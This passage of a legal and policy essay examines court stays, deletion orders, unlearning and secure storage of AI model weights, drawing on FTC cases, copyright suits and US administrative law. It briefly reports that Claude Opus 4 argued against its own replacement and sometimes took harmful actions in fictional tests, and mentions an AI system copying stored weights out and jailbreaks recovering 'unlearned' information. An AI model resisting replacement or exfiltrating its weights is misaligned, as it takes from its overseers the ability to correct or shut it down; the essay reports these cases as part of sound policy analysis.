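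On 31 January, the day before the deadline, Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court paused the cull. He accepted that killing the birds before the court could hear the case would do irreparable harm to the farm. The law provided compensation of up to $3,000 per ostrich, but the owners said that decades of breeding and their plans to study the birds' antibodies could not be replaced. As in the worked example, the destruction was on hold while the measure that contained the danger, here the farm's quarantine, stayed in force.

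On 13 May, Justice Russel Zinn upheld the cull as a reasonable use of the agency's expertise and of its policy of killing infected flocks. The Federal Court of Appeal granted a new stay on 20 June, heard the appeal in July and dismissed it on 21 August. Officials took control of the farm on 22 September. Two days later, the Supreme Court of Canada paused the cull again while it considered whether to hear the case, but left the birds in the agency's custody. It declined the case on 6 November, and marksmen began shooting the more than 300 remaining ostriches that evening.

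The stays delayed a lawful order by about nine months. During that time, infected or recovering birds might have passed the virus to wild animals or people, and the agency fined the farm, whose quarantine it considered inadequate. Supporters camped on the property, which made the eventual cull harder and more expensive. But the stays also let three courts examine the order while it could still be reversed, and the flock would still have been alive if any of them had ruled for the farm.

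The owners said that the surviving birds had been healthy since January and wanted to have them tested, but the agency refused. Nine months of waiting therefore produced almost no new evidence about whether the flock was still dangerous, and the cull then removed the chance to find out. The option value of a delay depends on learning something during it, so a court that pauses the deletion of a model could make tests a condition of the stay, with experts from both sides present. Stored weights are easier to contain than live ostriches, though they could still be stolen.

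### An automatic stay for deletion

The ostrich farm obtained its first stay with a day to spare. A developer with less time or a slower lawyer might not get one soon enough. A legislature could remove this risk by delaying the effect of every deletion order until the time for a challenge has passed and, if the developer sues, until a court has ruled.

Several legal systems already have rules of this kind. In Germany, a challenge to an administrative order generally suspends it automatically. The authority can order immediate enforcement if it gives specific written reasons, and a court can then restore the suspension. In the EU, by contrast, Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that an action before the Court of Justice does not suspend the challenged measure, though the Court can suspend it on request. A developer that disputes a Commission order under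 the AI Act would therefore have to ask the Court to suspend it.

An automatic stay is easiest to justify when it is short and covers only the deletion. In the earlier example, storing the weights for six months costs $1 million and the expected harm from theft over that time is $50 million, so a 30-day stay would cost about $8.5 million. A wrongful deletion costs $1 billion. The stay is therefore worth having if at least about 0.85 percent of deletion orders are unlawful, and no agency's record is likely to be much better than that. The stay also means judges don't have to rule overnight on a technical dispute they have barely had time to read about.

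Delay is the main drawback. If a stay is automatic, a developer has a reason to challenge every order, even when it expects to lose. Each extra month gives thieves and disloyal employees more time to steal the weights, and the developer might use the delay to make a hidden copy. The stay would be safer if it began only after the agency had confirmed that the model was off and the weights were out of the developer's sole control. It should also end after a fixed period unless a judge extends it, so that a developer with a weak case cannot keep a dangerous model in existence for years.

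The stay would need an exception for real emergencies, such as when intruders are already copying the weights from a system that nobody can disconnect. The agency could ask a judge to lift the stay within hours, based on evidence of that particular theft. A general statement that the model is dangerous should not be enough, because every deletion order will contain one.

Automatic stays would be a mistake for suspensions and for bans on publishing weights. A developer could turn a possibly dangerous model back on just by filing a lawsuit, or publish the weights before the court ruled, which no court could reverse. For these orders, the developer should have to persuade a judge to grant a stay.

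## Deleting a model or storing it unused

An automatic stay preserves a model's weights until a court rules. Someone has to safeguard them until then and destroy them if the court upholds the deletion order. Developers rarely have just one copy, which makes both tasks harder.

### What a complete deletion covers

During training, the developer regularly saves snapshots of a model's weights so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. The developer then copies the finished weights to many servers, often including a cloud company's, and makes backups and compressed versions that are cheaper to run. A deletion order that covered only the finished weights would leave the last few snapshots, and a little more training could turn one of them into nearly the same model.

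The order also has to specify which of the model's descendants it covers. A fine-tuned model is the original after further training on a smaller set of examples, and it keeps most of the original's abilities. A distilled model has its own weights but may have picked up the ability that worried the authority. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that a company's existing models also help it train later ones. An order covering every descendant could therefore extend to a company's whole product line, including models that nobody has raised concerns about, but an order covering none would be easy to evade. Testing each descendant for the dangerous ability is slower but much fairer.

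Even complete deletion may not remove the danger permanently. The developer still has its data, code and staff, and could train a similar model if it can afford to. An authority that objects to what the model can do would therefore have to forbid retraining as well. Like a suspension, a deletion order would also not affect copies that other people have already downloaded. For Meta's Llama models, these number in the millions, according to Wilf-Townsend.

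### Checking that nothing is left

An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from a particular machine but cannot prove that no copy exists anywhere, so authorities tend to rely on the company's word. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* describes a recent example. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave the photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling its users. In April 2026, after OkCupid had settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them and had not shared the data. Nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from those models survive elsewhere.

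An authority can ask for better evidence than this. It could require an inventory of every copy, compare it with file transfer records and the cloud companies' logs, and take sworn statements from the engineers who had access. Software can also search for files with the same digital fingerprint as the original weights, but this finds only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint.

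*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, gives a useful rule for judging claims of deletion. A failed inspection shows that the removal did not succeed, and a claim is unsupported if nobody has inspected the system. An outside company's acknowledgement of a deletion request does not verify that it has deleted anything. The survey does not deal with destroying whole models, but the rule fits them well. A court should treat a certificate of deletion as evidence about the systems somebody examined and as little more than a promise about the rest.

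### Why unlearning is not yet a substitute

If someone objects to only part of a model's training data, deleting the whole model seems wasteful. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that data's influence and keep everything else.

The strictest definition of unlearning compares the altered model with one trained without the removed data. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce different weights. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as training without the removed data would. Xu and colleagues stress that giving the same answers to a list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition. Retraining from the beginning without the removed data does meet it, but takes about as much computation as the first training run.

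Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights so that the model does badly on F and still does well on other material. But the model may stop giving an answer while keeping the information behind it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites experiments in which "forgotten" information came back when researchers rephrased a question, translated it into another language or added a jailbreak. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), a small amount of further training can also restore the information, and in one study even harmless data unrelated to the removed material was enough.

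These weaknesses matter less for hosted models if users can only send questions, because those users cannot retrain the model to recover information that appeared to have been removed. The developer can also add filters and fix leaks as people find them. This may be enough for a court that wants to stop a model from revealing someone's address. The developer cannot provide comparable protection once anyone can download the weights.

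Dangerous abilities are even harder to remove. Nobody can list the documents that taught a model to find flaws in software, so there may be no identifiable set of data to unlearn. Information can also return from outside the model, because many AI products keep searchable databases, memories of past conversations and stored results. Xu and colleagues found that testing a model alone could not show that information had been removed from the whole system or would stay out after later updates. For now, an authority can reasonably accept unlearning as a way to reduce a harm, but should not accept it as proof of deletion.

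### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has usually asked for the models themselves. Most of the cases below involved fairly small, specialised systems.

| Company and year | Alleged wrong | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Harvesting Facebook users' data after falsely saying it collected nothing that identified them | The data and any algorithms derived from it "in whole or in part" |
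| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting photos from closed accounts | The photos and any models developed with them |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | The data and any models developed with it |
| Ring, 2023 | Mishandling customers' home video recordings | The recordings and models developed from reviewing them, unless technically infeasible |
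| Edmodo, 2023 | Breaking children's privacy law in an educational service | Models developed with the unlawfully obtained data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using biased face recognition that misidentified shoppers as criminals | Shoppers' images and any models derived from them |

Everalbum had 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The FTC used similar wording in orders against the antivirus company Avast and the data company X-Mode in 2024, and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025.

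The wording of deletion orders changed little from case to case, although the alleged wrongs differed. Everalbum had allegedly built its models by deceiving the people in the photos, so destroying the models took away the gain. Rite Aid's system had allegedly harmed innocent shoppers, so destroying it removed a cause of the harm. Because much the same wording covered both cases, no one had to explain which purpose deletion served.

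Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on whether or when model deletion is appropriate. The FTC handles privacy cases almost entirely through settlements. Some needed a judge's approval, but the company had already agreed to the terms, so nobody argued in court that they were excessive. No company had challenged the FTC's power to order deletion, and the commission had never had to identify the exact legal basis for that power.

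A company that settles gives up its hearing voluntarily, so this does not violate due process. Settling can be sensible. A trial could easily cost a small firm more than its model is worth, for example. But the phrase "in whole or in part" came from cases in which neither side had much reason to test how far it reaches, and it would have very different effects on a leading general-purpose model.

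The FTC has not always insisted on deletion. When it accused Amazon in 2023 of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, it let the company keep its existing models and forbade only future training on recordings that should have been deleted. More recently it has moved away from the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Neither the OkCupid settlement, published the same day in March, nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required them.

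Regulatory decisions about AI are sometimes reversed, but reversing a deletion order would not bring back a model that had already been deleted. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool had allegedly produced fake customer reviews. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the commission now considered its original complaint legally insufficient and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. A new administration's policy clearly played a part, so the reversal does not in itself prove that the original order was a mistake. In Italy, the data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a court later overturned the decision.

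### Proportion and deterrence

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's formula a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires destroying an entire model if any of its training data was unlawful. He uses Shakespeare's complete works as an example. They come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. Shakespeare would therefore make up about 0.000009 percent of the training data, but if using the works had been illegal, OpenAI would still have to destroy the model. The same would be true for a single unlawful blog post.

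FTC officials have often defended deletion as disgorgement, a remedy that takes away the profit from a wrong. Wilf-Townsend objects that disgorgement covers only the profit the wrong produced, while deleting a model that owes nearly all its value to lawful data would take away far more. The threat of deletion could also let anyone with a minor claim demand an enormous settlement.

He proposes that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica, deletion is likely to be fair. If little of it does, the judge should ask whether the company broke the law knowingly, how much harm the model will keep causing, what the company and the public would lose if it were deleted, and whether filters, further training or a licence fee would be enough.

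He draws a comparison with property law. When a builder honestly misjudges a boundary and a large building extends slightly onto a neighbour's land, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay. They are less forgiving if the builder knew it was crossing the boundary. Similarly, a developer that unknowingly bought a data set with a few unlawful files would usually pay damages and keep its model, while one that repeatedly ignored the law could lose it.

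Supporters of deletion reply that companies treat fines as a business expense. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 over children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly because Google would keep a prediction algorithm that the data had made more valuable. Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, wrote that companies should learn from deletion that illegal data collection is "Not worth it." *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2024) argues that businesses causing algorithmic harm should face losing significant parts of their AI work, including data sets and models.

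This argument is stronger in the United States than it might be elsewhere, because the FTC often can't fine a company for a first deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that a statute the commission had used to recover unlawful profits did not allow it to do so. Deletion avoids both limits because it forbids future use and collects no money. Without it, a company might keep everything it gained. Privacy injuries are also hard to price, and a judge can order deletion without putting a figure on them.

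But a deterrent should still bear some relation to the harm. Suppose a privacy violation does $2 million of harm and the FTC catches one violator in ten. A $20 million penalty would remove the expected profit if the company gained no more than the victims lost. Destroying a $1 billion model would cost the company fifty times as much, while destroying a worthless one would deter nobody. Deletion therefore punishes owners according to the value of their models, regardless of the harm they did. Letting the FTC impose fines would address the deterrence problem more directly.

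Wilf-Townsend designed his test for unlawful data, and it needs some adjustment for a dangerous model. How much of the model's value came from particular data hardly matters if the model can help somebody build a weapon. The likely future harm and the available alternatives matter much more. One alternative is secure storage, which his article does not examine.

### Destruction as a copyright remedy

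American copyright law explicitly allows a court, as part of a final judgment, to order the destruction of unlawful copies and of items that can be used to make them (17 U.S.C. § 503(b)). The New York Times relied on this provision when it sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked the court to destroy every GPT model that incorporates its articles.

A judge has no duty to grant such a request, even if the newspaper wins. The usual test for a permanent injunction resembles the one for a preliminary injunction, except that the plaintiff has already won the case and must show that money would not be an adequate remedy. Here the developer gets a full trial before the judge orders anything, which is much better procedure than most of the emergency orders in 2026 involved.

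The main dispute so far is whether training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California accepted this defence in 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, while a Delaware judge rejected it for a legal research tool that competed with the copyright owner. In the *Times* case, Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department had supported the AI companies. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the judge had not ruled on fair use by the start of November.

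A separate question is whether the weights themselves contain an unlawful copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, counted more than one hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI and found that no US court had yet decided the question. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, but the decision is under appeal. An English court, relying on different evidence, reached the opposite conclusion about the image model Stable Diffusion.

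Whether a model contains a copy of a work may depend on the model and the work. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Given 50 tokens from anywhere in the text, it continues with the next 50 word for word more than 95 percent of the time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that such a model contains a copy, but only of works that people can extract easily. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these disputes, though he had no clients as of July 2026. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) takes the stricter view that weights are stable files from which a machine can recover protected text, so a filter that blocks the output leaves the unlawful copy in place.

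Even the stricter view does not require destroying the model. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a series of remedies that starts with a narrow injunction or a continuing royalty and reserves destruction for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement. One intermediate remedy would ban a model for as long as the company would have needed to develop it lawfully. This would remove the company's unfair advantage but leave the weights intact, so an appeals court could still lift the ban early.

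Courts have been cautious about orders much milder than deletion. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, partly because the scope of their request was too vague, as Su Li explains in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy*. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims about pirated books. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the reported terms included destroying disputed material, but the company kept its models. As in the FTC's cases, the settlement meant no judge had to decide whether a leading model should be destroyed.

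### Storing the weights instead

An authority can get most of what it wants from deletion by making sure that nobody runs the model. The weights need little storage, since a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a single ordinary drive. The main expense is preventing people from accessing them.

Careful storage would begin with the same inventory that deletion requires. The developer would encrypt one or two complete copies, move them to machines with no network connection, and erase the others under inspection. It would also need to store the software and settings that the model needs to run, along with its test results and usage records. Engineers from both sides should check that the copies load and work before anyone seals them, because a court might later order the model's return.

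A standard cryptographic method can divide the key into three shares, for the developer, the agency and a custodian appointed by the court. Any two shares rebuild the key, but one share alone reveals nothing. Neither the developer nor the agency should hold the whole key, because the developer could secretly restart the model, and the agency would be holding valuable weights that a rival or another part of the government might want.

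Requiring all three shares would protect better against theft, but losing any one of them would then destroy the model by accident. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of losing its share, the chance of accidental deletion is about 3 percent when the key needs all three shares and about 0.03 percent when it needs two. If each share has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough shares is 0.0001 percent when the key needs all three and about 0.03 percent when it needs two. For most models, requiring two of the three shares seems a sensible compromise, since the thief would also have to steal the encrypted weights.

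The court could open the storage for a limited purpose, such as testing the model. If the developer won, two holders would combine their shares and restore the model. If the developer lost and had no appeals left, the holders would destroy their shares, and the encrypted copies would become unreadable wherever they were. This would make the final deletion somewhat easier to verify, because at least two holders would have to cheat by keeping a share. It would not prevent someone from using an unencrypted copy hidden before the process began.

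A general rule could go further than the preservation duty in the *AI Kill Switch Act* and forbid destroying any model before final judgment unless a judge finds that nobody can store it safely.

### What the chance to reverse a mistake is worth

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about the redwood forest gives a way to decide how long storage is worthwhile. Suppose an agency has already suspended a model, and the trial will include tests that settle whether it is dangerous. Storing the weights until then is better than deleting them now when

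p × V > S + (1 − p) × q × D

where p is the chance that the model turns out to be safe, V is what it will be worth when the court rules, S is the cost of storage, q is the chance that someone steals the weights in the meantime, and D is the harm a thief could do with a dangerous model.

Suppose the model is worth $500 million today but loses half its value every year as competitors improve. The trial ends in a year, when the model will be worth $250 million, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is safe. The possibility of restoring it is therefore worth 0.2 × $250 million, or $50 million. Secure storage costs $2 million. The chance of theft is 0.1 percent, and a thief with a dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.001 × $20 billion, or $16 million. The total expected cost of storage is $18 million, which is $32 million less than the possibility of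 restoring the model is worth. With the other figures unchanged, storage is worthwhile if the chance that the model is safe is at least about 8 percent.

Deletion would be the better choice if the case took two years. By then the model would be worth only $125 million and the chance to restore it $25 million, while storage would have cost $36 million. Halving the chance of theft would make storage the better choice again, because it would lower the two-year cost to $20 million. A court can therefore strengthen the case for storing a model by ruling quickly as well as by improving security.

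The calculation also assumes that the tests take place. Without them, as in the ostrich case, the wait would mostly postpone the same decision.

### When deletion is the better choice

Security matters most in this calculation. In the one-year example, deletion becomes the better choice once the chance of theft exceeds about 0.3 percent. If intruders are already inside the developer's systems and the chance is 5 percent, the expected harm is $800 million, far more than the $50 million that storage could save. The same applies if employees are leaking the weights, or if an AI system with access to the storage might copy them out. In these cases, deletion is justified even though it might destroy a safe model, unless someone can move the weights to safety in time.

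No one can measure a 0.3 percent chance of theft, so an authority that claims the weights cannot be secured should have to describe the specific weakness, which an engineer can check.

Deletion can also be the better choice when a mistake would do little harm. A company can train a replacement for a small face-recognition model in weeks, using lawfully obtained photos, so storing the original under guard for years would be unreasonable. The people in the original photos also have an interest in the company not keeping a model trained on their data, even in secure storage. In a case like Everalbum's, it would be enough to keep the model until the deadline for a challenge has passed. Everalbum agreed to the deletion, so even that was unnecessary.

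### Developers' promises and the model's own interests

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, already keeps its old models by choice. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and described the step as low-cost, which supports the example's assumption that storage is cheap for a developer of this size. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

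Anthropic's promise makes it unlikely that a mistaken suspension will become permanent through neglect, but it has limits. Anthropic keeps the weights itself and has not promised continued public access. The promise ends if the company ceases to exist, which is when a valuable model might most need a custodian. As a voluntary policy, it also cannot override a lawful deletion order.

Most of Anthropic's reasons for storing retired models concern people. Some users prefer an older model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also had a safety concern, because in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes resorted to harmful actions when the scenario left no other way to prevent it. The company hopes that storing models instead of deleting them will make such behaviour less likely.

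The reason Anthropic called most speculative is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. If they do, deleting a model could wrong the model as well as its owner. Storing it would leave time to find out whether they do. Anthropic therefore also interviews models before retirement and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

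*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the Substack Meditations on Digital Minds, considers the commitments a good precedent but doubts that keeping the weights directly benefits the models much. A stored model does not run, so it presumably experiences nothing, and it benefits only if somebody restarts it. It is unclear whether any interests would belong to the weights, to a single conversation or to the character that appears in many conversations. A model's statements that it wants to survive are weak evidence that it does, because it learned to write from people who want to survive.

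A court rarely needs to decide whether a model has interests, because the ordinary reasons for storing it will usually be enough. In a close case, the model's possible interests could reasonably justify keeping the weights for another year, but they are much too uncertain to justify keeping weights that someone is likely to steal and use to kill people.

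## Who makes the rule, who brings the case and who judges it

A hearing does little for a developer if the official in charge has already accused the developer in public and would have to admit a mistake to change position. A legislature can reduce this problem by having different people set the standard, bring the case and decide it. How much process each of them owes the developer depends on whether the government is making a general rule or judging one party.

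### Two tax disputes in Denver

The distinction comes from two cases about property taxes. Around 1900, Denver paved the streets of a district around Eighth Avenue and divided the cost among the landowners there. The city promised in a published notice that its council would hear any written objections filed within 30 days. Wolfe Londoner and other owners filed a long list of objections, including that the city was charging equal amounts for properties that had not benefited equally. The council met without telling them, declared that nobody had objected to how it divided the cost, and approved the charges.

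In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver*, Moody (1908) held for the Supreme Court that the owners should have had a hearing before the tax became "irrevocably fixed". Colorado's courts would not consider their objections afterwards, so the council was their only chance to be heard. Written objections were not enough, because the owners also had a right to support them with argument, "however brief", and if necessary with informal proof. Courts have since accepted written exchanges alone in many settings, including the terrorism cases behind *Hesai*. But a deletion order that takes effect before judicial review would leave a developer in much the same position as the owners in *Londoner*.

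In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), a company that owned land in Denver complained that state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent without giving it a hearing. The company lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in Londoner's case, wrote that not everyone can have a direct voice in a rule that applies to "more than a few people". He wrote that general laws can hurt people "sometimes to the point of ruin" without a hearing, and that their political power over the lawmakers protects them. He said the paving dispute was different because it concerned a small number of owners, each affected on individual grounds.

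Lawyers now use the two cases to distinguish rulemaking, which sets requirements for a whole class of parties or models, from adjudication, which applies the law to one named party or model based on its particular facts. The division makes practical sense because a developer usually has the best evidence about its own model but no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept from all models. Hearing from the developer can therefore prevent a factual mistake about its model.

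### What each procedure requires

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, headed *Rule making*, requires an agency to publish its proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone interested, and briefly explain the final version. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The agency can skip the comments if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, or if the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function.

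For adjudication, section 554 requires much more. The agency must tell the party which facts and law it relies on, consider the party's evidence and any settlement offer, and hold a hearing if they cannot agree. But section 554 applies only when another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Without such a statute, a developer depends mainly on the Fifth Amendment.

Section 554 also exempts decisions that rest "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An agency could argue that it needs no formal hearing to ban a model that failed a safety test. The exemption makes sense for simple measurements, such as weighing a sack of grain, where a hearing would add nothing. The results of AI tests are much more open to dispute because they can depend on how the tester words a request, how many attempts the model gets and which other models the tester compares it with. Anthropic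 and the government disagreed about these questions in June.

### Orders that work as rules

Rulemaking and adjudication are harder to tell apart for AI, partly because so few companies build leading models that an order against one can set the standard for the rest. After the June letter, which named a single company, Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) warned that individual enforcement decisions can accumulate until they function like a rule that nobody proposed.

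He distinguished two standards the government might have been applying. An incremental-risk standard restricts a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do. A capability standard restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if others have it too. Suppose four companies offer models equally good at finding software flaws. If an agency suspends one model under a capability standard, the other three companies should expect the same treatment. Under an incremental-risk standard, the agency would probably have suspended none. The other three companies therefore have a large stake in the case, but they have no general right to take part in it.

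Rulemaking would let them comment, along with customers and security researchers. It is also slow, and Hoefer accepts that events often outpace it. The Supreme Court decided in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that agencies may develop new standards case by case, partly because they cannot foresee every problem. An agency that has to act at once could still publish the standard behind its order and invite comments while the order is in force. The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* would use both rules and orders.

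### Rules that target one company

An agency can also write a general rule that applies to only one company. It might forbid the release of any model above a certain size that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, knowing that only one model qualifies. The company would then get no individual hearing, although it would have as much to lose as it would from an order that named it.

Courts sometimes consider whom a rule affects as well as how it is worded. In *Harris v. Riverside* (1990), a county changed its zoning plan knowing that this would prohibit what one landowner planned to do, and the Ninth Circuit held that he had a right to a hearing. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) traces such decisions to an older constitutional doctrine against "class legislation", which forbade laws that arbitrarily favoured or burdened one group.

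A developer could make the same argument, but it would sometimes be wrong. If one company is ahead of its competitors, even a fair safety rule may apply only to that company at first. Counting the companies affected is therefore a poor test. A better test is whether the rule will apply equally to the next company that reaches the threshold, and whether the agency relied on disputed facts about a particular model. If it did, the developer should be able to contest those facts individually.

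Holmes's view that political power protects people from unfair rules also needs some qualification. A leading AI company can lobby Congress far more effectively than a Denver landowner could. But it may lose that influence if it falls out with the administration, which is when it is most likely to face a hostile rule.

### Keeping accusers out of the decision

Separation of functions means that the people who investigate and argue a case don't also decide it. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (reproduced on OpenJurist), an appeals court explained that Congress wanted to reduce the unfairness of having one agency investigate, argue and decide a case. Under section 554(d), an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or advise on the decision, except openly as a witness or lawyer. The employee who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators'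 supervision or discuss disputed facts privately with one side.

The section makes a large exception for "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". An agency head can therefore approve an investigation, authorise the charges and make the final decision. The section also exempts applications for initial licences. If Congress required companies to get a licence before releasing a model, the staff who had argued against a release could also advise on whether to allow it. Section 554 does not apply to export controls, so even the separation among junior staff would not have protected Anthropic in June.

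The Constitution adds only a little. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a Michigan doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It suspected him of practising under another name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. After a closed investigative hearing, the board planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his Wisconsin licence. Larkin argued that the board could not fairly judge charges arising from its own investigation.

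The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest and able to change their minds, and it compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides over the trial. A challenger needs further evidence of bias, such as that the decision-maker has money at stake or has been the target of the challenger's personal abuse or criticism. While the case was under way, the board nevertheless began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it.

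In a footnote that is important for emergency orders, the Court said that letting officials review their own earlier decisions raises problems that Larkin's case did not, and it cited cases that required a different person to conduct the review. If a cabinet secretary suspends a model and hears the developer two weeks later, the secretary is reviewing a decision that has already driven away customers and made headlines. When the government acts before holding a hearing, the later hearing is the main safeguard, so someone other than the official who issued the order should conduct it.

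More recent law may go further. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have heard a case in which he had taken part years earlier as district attorney. Vollmer relies on this decision in *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* to argue that an agency head who votes to bring charges should not judge them. On his account, an agency with several commissioners could disqualify individuals when necessary, but a department with a single secretary would find this harder and would need to give the decision to somebody else.

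### What *Jarkesy* changed

The Supreme Court has recently required that some penalties be tried outside the agency seeking them. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, had accused the fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. It tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty on him and his firm. The Court held by six votes to three that they were entitled to a jury in a federal court, because the penalty was meant to punish and deter and the charges closely resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication*, Chief Justice John Roberts objected to letting the executive branch act as "prosecutor, judge, and jury".

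The Court limited this principle on 4 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. The justices held, eight to one, that the order did not violate the right to a jury, because it was not binding. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the government wins a new trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Meanwhile, no interest builds up and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid penalty against the company.

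An agency that wants to fine an AI developer can follow the FCC's example or go straight to court. Export controls may be an exception, because the Congressional Research Service lists foreign commerce among the areas where Congress has been able to let agencies decide without a jury.

Suspensions, deployment bans and deletions are orders to do or stop doing something, which courts have traditionally issued without a jury. A developer could therefore have a right to a jury over a $300,000 fine but not over an order to delete a $1 billion model. The developer could argue that deletion is also a punishment when officials use it to deter others, as the FTC sometimes has, but this argument is untested. The FCC's method of issuing a non-binding order would not work for an urgent suspension, because the developer could keep running the model until the trial.

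### Why bias costs more when nobody can correct it

A biased official makes more mistakes, and a court can usually correct some of them. Suppose a mistaken suspension costs $50 million before a court rules and another $250 million if the court wrongly upholds it. An impartial official wrongly orders a suspension in 10 percent of cases and a hostile one in 15 percent, and the court corrects 60 percent of these mistakes. Hostility then adds 0.05 × ($50 million + 0.4 × $250 million), or $7.5 million, to the expected cost of each case. Without the court, it would add $15 million.

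If a $1 billion model is deleted before any review, the same hostility adds $50 million in losses per case. The court cannot reduce that loss afterwards, so an impartial first decision is the only protection against bias.

Bias in the developer's favour can do as much harm, for example when it leads officials to let a company publish dangerous weights. Officials may be reluctant to block a model that their own department uses or that they have praised as a national success. These mistakes are also less likely to reach a court, because American judges rarely review an agency's choice not to act. Separating the decision from the investigation should therefore protect the public from officials who are too friendly to a developer, as well as protecting developers from officials biased against them.

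### Three ways to divide the work

Governments can divide the work of making rules, bringing cases and judging them in several ways. The table compares an American agency that issues orders itself, one that must ask a court for them, and the European Commission under the EU's AI Act.

| Question | Agency decides | Agency must sue | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | Agency staff | Agency staff, using reports from independent evaluators | The AI Office, a part of the Commission |
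| Who decides? | The agency's leadership, sometimes after an in-house judge | A federal judge | The Commission |
| When can the developer answer? | Before or after the order, depending on the statute and due process | During the lawsuit, or soon after a provisional order | Normally at least 10 working days before the decision |
| What if the developer goes to court? | The order applies unless a judge pauses it | No lasting order exists until the judge grants one | The order applies unless the EU's court suspends it |

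### An agency that decides for itself

The main argument for this design is expertise. Few people can test a leading AI model well, and an agency might need all of them on one team. Splitting them into investigators and deciders would weaken both groups. The officials who ran the tests also understand the results best, while a judge would have to learn the subject from competing experts. Wisconsin's board had a similar advantage because its members were practising doctors.

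Another argument for in-house decisions is speed, because an agency that has already studied a model can suspend it within hours. But that speed comes from the power to act first, so it is a weak reason to let the agency make the final decision too. In-house proceedings can also be extremely slow. The SEC's judge ruled against Jarkesy in 2014, and the commissioners did not issue their final order until 2020.

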